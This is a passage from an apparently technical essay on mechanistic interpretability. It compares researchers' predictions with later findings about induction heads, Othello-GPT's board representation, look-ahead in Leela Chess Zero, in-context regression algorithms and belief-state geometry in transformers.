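The simple explanation is that the induction heads' queries come only from the current token, their keys only from the previous-token head, and the information they copy only from the token they attend to. Tested one at a time, these three claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90%. Tested together, they recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

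| Explanation | Share recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Simple algorithm | 35% |
| Add the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 62% |
| Let queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads unchanged for queries and keys | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| Also allow for some exceptions in the previous-token head | 89% |

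The improvement from using three tokens makes sense. On AXRP, Nanda gave the example of a headline, "Red cat found in Berkeley", that appears again later. A second "Red cat found in" is much stronger evidence that "Berkeley" comes next than a second "in" alone. The exceptions in the last row are less elegant. The previous-token head behaves differently around certain quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at full stops and the word "to".

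Scrubbing puts information from the wrong text into the model, which can distort a head's output as well as remove information it needs. The share recovered can even be negative, so the 35% doesn't mean that the simple algorithm is 35% correct. The researchers revised their explanation after seeing how earlier versions did on the same model, so the 89% measures how well they came to understand that model, and the same explanation might do worse on another. Recovery was also lower when they tested all tokens instead of those that favour induction.

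The test still shows that the simple account leaves out inputs that matter. Before sharing the result, Redwood asked some of the researchers who worked on the induction-heads paper to guess how much the simple explanation would recover, and their guesses were roughly right. The individual guesses aren't public, but this is a rare case in which interpretability researchers made a forecast before learning the answer. Elhage and colleagues had also presented the simple circuit as the minimal version and noted that others could be more complicated.

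However, a software bug had led them to describe composition in their own two-layer model as simpler than it was. The faulty calculation happened to respond strongly to the connection expected of an induction circuit and to filter out others, which is partly why the original diagram looked tidy. The corrected measurements showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens.

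### Other heads behind in-context learning

Later work has made the larger claim about in-context learning less convincing, at least for tasks that a model learns from a few examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model should answer "slow", but exact copying can't produce a word that hasn't appeared in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of the task. When they added this function vector to the activations for a prompt without examples, the model often performed the task.

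Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in twelve language models. Their ablations showed that performance on tasks with a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads began as induction heads and changed during training, so induction heads may be a step towards the later mechanism. This also fits the earlier warning that the heads responsible for in-context learning when it first appears might not be the ones responsible at the end of training.

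This result doesn't directly refute the original claim, because Olsson and colleagues measured how loss falls over a long text, not how accurately a model does tasks from examples. A model can lower its loss a lot by copying names and repeated phrases without getting better at finding opposites. But many people use "in-context learning" to mean doing tasks from examples, and the evidence now favours function-vector heads as the mechanism for that.

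The idea of looser induction has held up better. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified concept-level induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word even when it spans several tokens. These heads matter for tasks such as translating words, while token-level induction heads matter for copying nonsense exactly. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models tended to paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Large models therefore do use an abstract form of induction, but they divide abstract and exact copying between separate heads more than earlier examples of heads that did both had suggested.

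Besides these two kinds of head, some researchers have proposed another explanation for in-context learning, which is that transformers can fit a regression to the examples in a prompt. Induction heads also have uses beyond in-context learning. For instance, they are part of the circuit GPT-2 uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence.

### Scoring the mechanism and the larger claim

The account of the copying mechanism should be scored separately from the claim about its role in in-context learning, since the first could be right even if the second were wrong.

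| Claim | Where it applies | Finding | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recorded prediction | Anthropic's first two-layer models | Two heads copy what followed an earlier match | Unanticipated; natural candidate for representation and procedure |
| Simple copying circuit (2021) | Redwood's two-layer model | Main route present, but queries and keys use more information | Partly matched |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning (2022) | Larger models | Abstract induction exists, but function-vector heads matter more for tasks with a few examples | Partly matched |

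For the original discovery of induction heads, the most plausible sources of prior expectations are previous-token heads for the representation and text compression for the procedure, with no comparable source for the wiring. Anthropic's 2021 description counts as a recorded prediction about Redwood's model because the two companies' models were similar enough in design. The description was accurate about the representation and broadly accurate about the procedure, but its account of the wiring was incomplete.

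The last label, "partly matched", is the most debatable. Someone who takes in-context learning to mean learning a task from examples could reasonably call the 2022 claim contradicted. "Partly matched" seems fairer because the claim also covered abstract induction, which researchers later found. The 2022 paper also defined in-context learning by the fall in loss, and how much of that fall is due to induction heads in large models remains unsettled.

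## Recorded predictions about game-playing networks

Researchers' predictions are on record for Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, but not for induction heads. Two well-known researchers disagreed about how Othello-GPT stored the state of the board, and later work showed which of them was right.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, often because of a move several squares away.

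### A board that the network never saw

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play, with no board, colours or rules. The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization couldn't explain this, because another copy, trained without the quarter of all possible games that open on the square C5, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

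The researchers then trained probes to tell from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. At its best layer, it was wrong about 20.4% of squares. A non-linear probe, a small two-layer network, was wrong about only 1.7%. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, the non-linear probe got at least 25% of squares wrong, so its accuracy must have depended mostly on what the trained network had learned, rather than on the probe's own ability to work out the board from a record of the moves.

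To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the non-linear probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.68 without the adjustment to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. They concluded that the network represents the board and that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

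### Two opposed predictions

Othello-GPT seemed to be a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features as directions in their activations. Networks would be expected to store features this way because a weighted sum is enough to read them, and neurons already start from a weighted sum, so they can use such features without extra work. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but no linear probe could read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, even though the network evidently used it.

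According to Neel Nanda, who began working on the puzzle in early 2023, Chris Olah had discussed it with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors. Nanda understood that Olah had pre-registered a prediction that the non-linear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly non-linear.

This record is good by the field's standards, but it is second-hand. Nanda published it after finding the answer, and no dated statement by Olah is public. However, Nanda thanked both Olah and Wattenberg for comments on the account that contains it, so either could have corrected it. Wattenberg's view also has a separate public record in the 2022 paper, which reached the same conclusion. Nanda also recalled leaning towards a linear representation of simpler features, but this recollection doesn't count as a recorded prediction.

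Nanda found the answer while patching activations and looking for neurons he could interpret, not by testing Olah's prediction directly. During the project, which took about 20 hours, he noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded on black's turns when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on white's turns when D1 was black and E2 was white. In both cases, D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

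### Why a linear probe for black fails

Suppose the network stores a disc's owner as a number $m$, which is +1 for the player about to move and −1 for the opponent. One black disc and one white disc stay where they are for two moves.

| Move | Player about to move | $m$ for the black disc | $m$ for the white disc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Black | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | White | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe for black computes $wm + b$, which should be positive for the black disc and negative for the white one. Over the two moves, the probe outputs $w+b$ and $-w+b$ for the black disc, and the same two values in the opposite order for the white disc, so no choice of $w$ and $b$ can separate the two discs.

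Giving the linear probe whose turn it is as a second input doesn't help. Let $p$ be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, so that the probe computes $wm + vp + b$. For the black disc, both $w+v+b$ and $-w-v+b$ must be positive, so their sum, $2b$, must be too. For the white disc, both $-w+v+b$ and $w-v+b$ must be negative, which requires a negative $b$. A non-linear probe can avoid this contradiction by multiplying $m$ and $p$, because $mp$ is always +1 for black and −1 for white. Nanda suspected that Li's non-linear probe had learned something like this.

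The failed linear probe still classified about 80% of squares correctly, but most of that accuracy could come from identifying empty squares. About 53% of squares are empty on average, and a linear probe can identify them. Choosing the colours of the rest at random would bring its accuracy to about 76%.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the options on Li's original network.

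| Probe | Categories | Accuracy at the best layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

They also replaced Li's elaborate intervention with simple addition. To make a disc change hands, they added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d$$

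where $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the older method did (0.12). Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02.

An accuracy of 99% could be misleading if most of the board were easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of baselines for probes, therefore compares the linear probe with a baseline that assumes discs never change colour. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, so it recovers most of the information that flips add.

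### What the successful prediction covered

Olah correctly predicted the form of the representation but, judging by Nanda's account, did not predict that it was coded relative to the player. A researcher who believed the prediction but kept training linear probes for black and white would still not have found the representation.

Coding pieces as the player's or the opponent's, instead of white or black, had precedents. Nanda mentions that Haoxing Du had already observed this coding in networks that play Go, and the engineers of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, label the pieces this way in its network's input. It is therefore a natural coding to test, but Li's team, who knew the game and the network well, didn't try it.

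The linear representation hypothesis may be hard to disprove, because a researcher who finds that one feature isn't linear can look for another that is. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this problem. Whether a network represents the distance between two planets linearly may depend on whether the natural quantity is distance or its square, which appears in the law of gravity. In Othello, however, the new feature was simple and accurate, and changing it changed the network's moves as expected. Olah's prediction could have failed if researchers had found no such feature, although a failed search would have been less conclusive than a successful one.

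The result also holds in other networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hazineh and colleagues that found linear representations of the board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence that several other language models learn the board's layout when retrained on Othello.

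In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026), Wattenberg and two colleagues looked for structure beneath the linear directions. An ordinary set of probes has 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares, and nothing in it reflects that D4 is next to D5. The new probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state, and scores each combination as

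$$\text{score}(s,c) = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

where the matrix $B$ is a linear function of the network's activations. For any given square and state the score is still linear in the activations, but all the squares now share the same three state vectors.

A version with 52 numbers per square and 2 per state reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to about the same size with a general-purpose method gave only 85%. About 60% of the nearest neighbours among the square vectors were also neighbours on the board. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT itself uses this structure. They note that a researcher has to know what structure to look for before training such a probe. In this case the general form came from Paul Smolensky's 1990 work on how networks could represent symbols.

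### From the board to the moves

Othello-GPT can't update the board after each move, as a person programming Othello probably would, because information in a transformer only moves up through the layers. If layer 5 finishes the board for move 20, layer 2 can't use it when the network works on move 21. Because the network has only eight layers and a game can last up to 60 moves, it has to work out each board largely from scratch.

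Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered parts of the network. In the first layer, attention heads pass along which squares players have already used, which is enough to identify nearly all the empty ones. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The network also uses linear directions to represent which discs the latest move flipped, an encoding the researchers call unexpected. When they subtracted these directions, the network largely predicted as if the discs hadn't flipped.

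Nanda had suggested before this paper that many early circuits would compute the board together and many later circuits would use it. If so, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. It usually does in the first half of a game, but from about move 30 the legal moves sometimes appear before the whole board, and this becomes more common towards the end. The researchers were surprised. They suggest that the network can use a shortcut late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. The board still matters then, since editing it in the second half of a game changed the predicted moves to match almost perfectly.

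In 2024, Jennifer Lin and three colleagues looked more closely at how the network fills in the board. Singh and colleagues describe one rule that Lin's team found in a second-layer neuron. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule applies only to that part of the board, and it can go wrong when one of those discs belongs to the other player, in which case later layers have to correct it.

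Lin's team also found 610 neurons that detect patterns making a particular move legal. The team's best guess was that Othello-GPT works out the board by adding up many local rules, which are often right and partly cancel one another's mistakes, and that it has no compact algorithm for the task. The team couldn't rule out that a compact algorithm exists alongside these rules.

Singh and colleagues tested how well such rules predict each neuron's activation. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, which they number 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

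Singh and colleagues then tested whether the neurons behaved as their trees predicted. A square can be legal because of discs along a diagonal or a row. They removed the neurons whose trees matched one pattern and measured how often the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, this happened in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons are therefore fairly specific, but in most positions removing them did not lower the move's probability that far. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that other mechanisms are involved. They also cite work by Maar that found circuits which pass changes of ownership from move to move and don't fit simple rules.

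Othello-GPT has the internal representation of the board that one might expect in a program that applies the rules of Othello, but nobody has found the expected procedure for applying them.

### How coherent the learned board is

If a network relies on the board, it should make the same predictions after two openings that lead to the same position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) applied this test to both of Li's networks, one trained on random games and the other on about 110,000 championship games. The network trained on random games recovered more of the game's structure. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises the problems with the championship network. This network accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same position, and it mostly produces invalid games once a small share of its moves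 are replaced with other legal ones.

Most of the evidence for an accurate board comes from the network trained on random games, so this conflicts less with the probes than it first seems. Even the non-linear probe was wrong about 9.4% of squares in the championship network. That network was trained on far fewer games, and human experts avoid many legal moves, so it had less need for a full board. Cao and colleagues found that the random-game network has weaknesses too, with the probability it gives to illegal moves rising during a game and reaching 7.1% by move 58.

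Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained their own networks on Othello, then fine-tuned them on small new tasks in which each board had a random label of 0 or 1. A network that bases its output on the board should give the same label to any two games that end in the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.703 on this, while one with no Othello training before the new tasks scored 0.708. The Othello-trained transformer was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843.

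Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that allow the same moves. When they fine-tuned one to output the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This result and the probing results can both be right, because a probe measures what a network's activations already contain, while this test measures what the network learns from further training. But the test weakens the stronger claim that if a probe can read the board from a network's activations, the network will use that board for any new task.

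Results in chess are similar. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of chess moves and argued from its predictions that it tracked the board, but they didn't examine its internals. Adam Karvonen later used probes to do that. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as evidence that chess networks can track the board too. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can make such a world model look sounder than it is.

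### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues studied the chess network in Leela Chess Zero, which receives the board directly and so doesn't need to reconstruct it. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. They removed the search and used only the network that suggests a move, which still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. They wanted to know whether this network looks ahead internally or relies on rules of thumb about the current position.

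Leela is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and it scores each move using only the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would also store future moves on the squares those moves involve. Because the guess appears in the same paper as the results, it doesn't count as a recorded prediction, but it did determine where they looked.

In one puzzle, white moves a knight to g6, black's pawn has to take it, and white's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, h4 should matter when it chooses the first move, even though that move doesn't involve h4. To find puzzles that needed look-ahead, the team started with 900,000 and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't.

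The researchers used activation patching with a slightly altered board, chosen to affect Leela's answer a lot and the weaker network's only a little. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's target, the most important other square had an average effect of only 0.55.

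The team also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's target square back to the first move's. Setting a single attention weight in this head to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

These results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles, but the puzzles are an unusual set. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The team also wasn't sure why the square of the opponent's reply mattered so much less than the square of the third move. They didn't work out the full algorithm or test whether Leela compares several lines of play.

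In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined whether the network considers more than one line of play and found evidence that it does. The network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but how far ahead this extends depends heavily on the position.

### Correct solutions that Leela doesn't play

Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that Leela got wrong because they saw no reason to expect the network to represent the best line in those cases. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that it often does. They converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move, as if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the activations after a middle layer gave the correct move, but those after the final layer gave a different one.

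The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them. The look-ahead seemed to work normally, because the future squares still mattered and probes could still read the coming moves. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and Leela played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. The part of the network that estimates who will win nearly always rated the position after the correct move higher.

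Sandmann and colleagues concluded that the later layers favour safe play and override the solution. When they pushed the activations away from that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Most of the solutions are sacrifices, so pushing the network towards aggressive play would probably have helped with many of them, whatever made the network miss them. The puzzles still show that researchers can describe an algorithm correctly and predict the wrong move, because another part of the network determines the final move.

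Researchers have also found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. Sandmann and colleagues cite two of these studies, one led by Bush and one by Taufeeque, as evidence that networks learn algorithms that affect their behavior. Players who don't think ahead do badly at both games, so networks that play them are among the most likely to plan, although researchers have since found a language model that plans its rhymes.

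### Scoring the game-playing networks

| Expectation | Level | Finding | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Othello-GPT's board is linear underneath (Olah) | Representation | Linear | Matched |
| Othello-GPT's board is truly non-linear (Wattenberg) | Representation | Linear | Contradicted |
| None on record for how it codes colour | Representation | Mine or yours | Unanticipated; natural candidate from other game-playing networks |
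| Early circuits compute the board and later ones use it (Nanda) | Procedure | Often fails late in the game | Partly matched |
| None on record for how it computes the board | Procedure | Many local rules, along with other mechanisms | Unanticipated |
| Chess transformers track the board (Toshniwal and colleagues) | Representation | Probes can read the board | Matched |
| None on record for Leela | Procedure | Look-ahead, which later layers can override | Unanticipated; natural candidate from chess programs for the look-ahead |

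The entry for Nanda is the most debatable, because the suggestion described in general terms how the network might be organised and didn't mention the end of the game. Without that entry, two of the three remaining predictions matched. Olah and Wattenberg took opposite sides of the same question, so one of them had to be right and the other wrong. Their disagreement shows that the answer was not obvious to experts, but counting both predictions pulls any success rate towards one half.

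## Algorithms worked out on paper before the network was opened

Olah predicted that Othello-GPT would represent the board linearly, but not which directions would encode it. Other researchers have mathematically derived much more exact candidate algorithms, in one case down to the entries of the weight matrices, and then compared them with trained networks. They studied transformers that fit a rule to examples in a prompt, predict the output of a random process, or keep track of objects as they change places.

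### One step of gradient descent as an attention layer

Suppose a prompt lists input-output pairs, $(x_1,y_1)$ to $(x_N,y_N)$, that all follow the same hidden rule $y=Wx$, and then gives a new input $x_q$. $W$ is different in every prompt, so a transformer with fixed weights has to work out the rule from the examples to predict $y_q$.

In late 2022 two groups independently proposed that transformers do this by running a textbook learning algorithm on the examples. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent, the kind of error-reducing adjustment used to train the network. They also proved that it can carry out ridge regression, which solves for $W$ directly but penalises large values. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient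 Descent*, found a simpler construction for gradient descent that needs only one attention layer.

The error to reduce is the average squared difference between the rule's outputs and the real ones:

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

Starting from $W=0$, one gradient step of size $\eta$ gives a new rule, and applying that rule to $x_q$ gives a prediction:

$$W_1=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i x_i^{\top},\qquad W_1x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

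The second formula is also what an attention head computes if its query is $x_q$, its keys are the inputs $x_i$, and the information it copies from each example is $y_i$. The head scores each example by $x_i\cdot x_q$, multiplies $y_i$ by that score and adds up the results. Ordinary attention first applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax so that the match would be exact.

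The layer also subtracts $W_1x_i$ from each example's $y_i$, which leaves the part that the rule doesn't yet account for. A second layer can take another step using what is left. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the hidden rule is to double the input, so the answer for an input of 3 is 6. If $\eta/N$ is 0.15, the first layer predicts $0.15\times(2\times1\times3+4\times2\times3)=4.5$. The remaining parts are 0.5 and 1, and the second layer uses them to add 1.125, for a total of 5.625.

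To check the construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer of this kind on random rules with ten inputs and ten examples per prompt. After they corrected for scale, the trained weights visibly matched the constructed ones. The correction doesn't affect the layer's output, because it multiplies one matrix by a number and divides another by the same number. A layer with weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones performed equally well. On inputs outside the training range, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way.

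This set-up puts each input and its output in the same token, which real text doesn't do. The researchers worked out that an extra layer could first copy each output next to its input. In a two-layer network trained on separate tokens, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token shortly before the error fell to that of one gradient step. Previous-token heads do much the same copying for induction heads.

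### Faster methods than gradient descent

The match was less exact in deeper networks. Trained networks with two and five layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent, which von Oswald and colleagues called somewhat surprising. They described these networks well with a variant, GD++, that also transforms the inputs at each step. But they had to tune ten numbers to match the five-layer network, so that result is weaker evidence than the match with one layer.

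Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, with softmax and MLP layers, and compared their predictions with those of several textbook methods. Single-layer networks came closest to one gradient step, but the match was not very close. Networks with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, and those with at least eight layers behaved more like ordinary least squares, which finds the best fit exactly. When the examples contained noise, the networks behaved like ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

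These comparisons concern only the outputs, and several procedures produce the least-squares answer, so the researchers also used probes to look for intermediate quantities. A summary of the examples, $X^{\top}Y$, became readable around layer 7 and the fitted rule around layer 12. Either construction would compute them in that order. Both constructions store these quantities linearly, but non-linear probes recovered them better than linear ones did.

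Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the speed at which predictions improve from layer to layer. Their main alternative to gradient descent was Iterative Newton, a method that repeatedly improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S=X^{\top}X$:

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_kX^{\top}y$$

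It is called a second-order method because it takes into account how the slope of the error changes, and not just the slope. In the doubling example, $S=1^2+2^2=5$, so $M$ should approach 0.2. If both methods begin with the rule $w=1.5$, their distances from the correct value of 2 are:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.125 | 0.125 |
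| Third | 0.031 | 0.0078 |
| Fourth | 0.0078 | 0.00003 |

At each step, gradient descent divides the error by four, while Newton's method squares the relative error. Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 inputs and read a prediction from each layer. In the middle layers, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to match this, in some cases hundreds for a single layer. On data that varied much more in some directions than in others, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still performed like 21 Newton iterations.

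The result rules out plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, because BFGS, another such method, fitted similarly. They also proved that a transformer can run Newton's method at one iteration per layer, but the trained network progressed about three times as fast, so it wasn't running that exact construction. They mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, who found that a variant of gradient descent can reach the same speed. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much one can modify gradient descent before it counts as a different algorithm.

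Researchers still describe the evidence differently. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) concludes that the solvers found so far are basically gradient descent, and calls this natural because attention multiplies inputs together, as gradient descent requires. But Newton's method also needs only multiplication and subtraction, so this is no reason to expect one method over the other. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) lists both kinds of method.

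It is even less clear whether pretrained language models learn from examples by gradient descent. Fu and colleagues cite one study that found these models behave much like models fine-tuned by gradient descent, and another, *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), that argued they don't learn this way. Von Oswald and colleagues had hypothesised that gradient-based learning explains in-context learning in general, but expected their results on simplified attention to explain only a limited part of it.

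### Belief updating in a small hidden Markov model

Computational mechanics, a theory first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, describes what a good predictor has to keep track of, but not the steps it uses to do so.

The theory applies to hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a small example that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point has to work out which of the three comes next. The observer's belief $\eta$ is a list of three probabilities. After token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

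$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
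| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A 1 as the first digit could be the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random digit that happened to be 1 (probability 1/6). The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer now assigns probability 2/3 to a random digit coming next.

After "1, 0" and after "1, 0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 only in the second case. A network that always predicts as well as possible therefore has to distinguish the two cases, even though its best prediction for the next token is the same in both.

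### The predicted fractal

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that contexts that lead to nearby points must also lead to similar predictions about the future. In the small example, the beliefs occupy only a few points. Another process, Mess3, also has three states, but its tokens are less informative, and repeated updating scatters the beliefs into a fractal of triangles within triangles.

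Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on Mess3's output would contain this fractal. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional part of its 64-dimensional activations that best matched the calculated beliefs, and saw a close copy of the fractal there.

A regression with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to produce almost any shape, so the researchers fitted it to 20% of the data and found that it worked about as well on the other 80%. When they assigned the same beliefs to the wrong sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

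The result was different for a process that emits two random digits and then a third that shows whether the two differ. Its 36 belief states often share the same next-token prediction. No single layer contained the predicted arrangement, but the activations from all layers together did. In these combined activations, the distances between belief states closely followed the calculated distances ($R^2=0.95$) and were much less related to differences in the next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$). This fits the theory, which requires the information to be present, but not necessarily in the last layer.

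The theory also doesn't require a linear representation. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, built by hand by Rick Goldstein, that solves the same task perfectly without a linear representation. Training could have produced a similar network, so the linear fit was a separate finding. The researchers hadn't tested how the network computes belief updates.

### A second fractal inside the network

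Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied belief updating in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The final activations formed the expected fractal, but those between the attention and MLP layers formed a different one, which the researchers described as unexpected.

The belief formula processes tokens in order, using each belief to calculate the next. An attention head instead collects information from all earlier positions at once and adds it up. The researchers therefore worked out what a head could achieve by treating each earlier token separately:

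$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big(\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, and each term is the correction to it from seeing only token $z_s$. For Mess3, these corrections are multiplied by $1-3x$ for each position further back, where $x$ is the chance of moving to each of the other states. With $x=0.15$, each token should get 55% as much attention as the token after it. The trained network's attention closely followed this pattern, and the vectors it copied pointed towards the corners of a triangle, as calculated. The MLP layer then turned the sum into something close to the correct belief.

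The paper describes the observed attention before deriving the formula, so it isn't clear how much the researchers had predicted. Either way, the 2024 theory correctly described the final beliefs but not how the network would compute them.

### Hidden Markov models in pretrained language models

In 2024 Shai and colleagues also wrote that they expected belief geometry in more general settings, including in-context learning. Balcells, Lee and colleagues tested this in six open language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). They gave the language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen those 30 in training. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the part of the activations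 that the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as good as before when they inserted values for the correct belief, but became much worse when they inserted values for an unrelated one.

The researchers chose processes that the models could predict almost optimally, so the theory passed in the cases where it most clearly applies. The evidence is much more limited for models processing less artificial sequences. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Levinson searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for similar shapes and found 13 candidates. Only a few passed a test of whether the shape carries information beyond its individual features, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses small transformers to extend the Mess3 experiment into a study of scale.

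In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked which algorithm produces a language model's predictions. They first trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model with three states. It attended mainly to a few recent tokens, which suggested that it predicts from a fixed window rather than updating a belief about the hidden state step by step.

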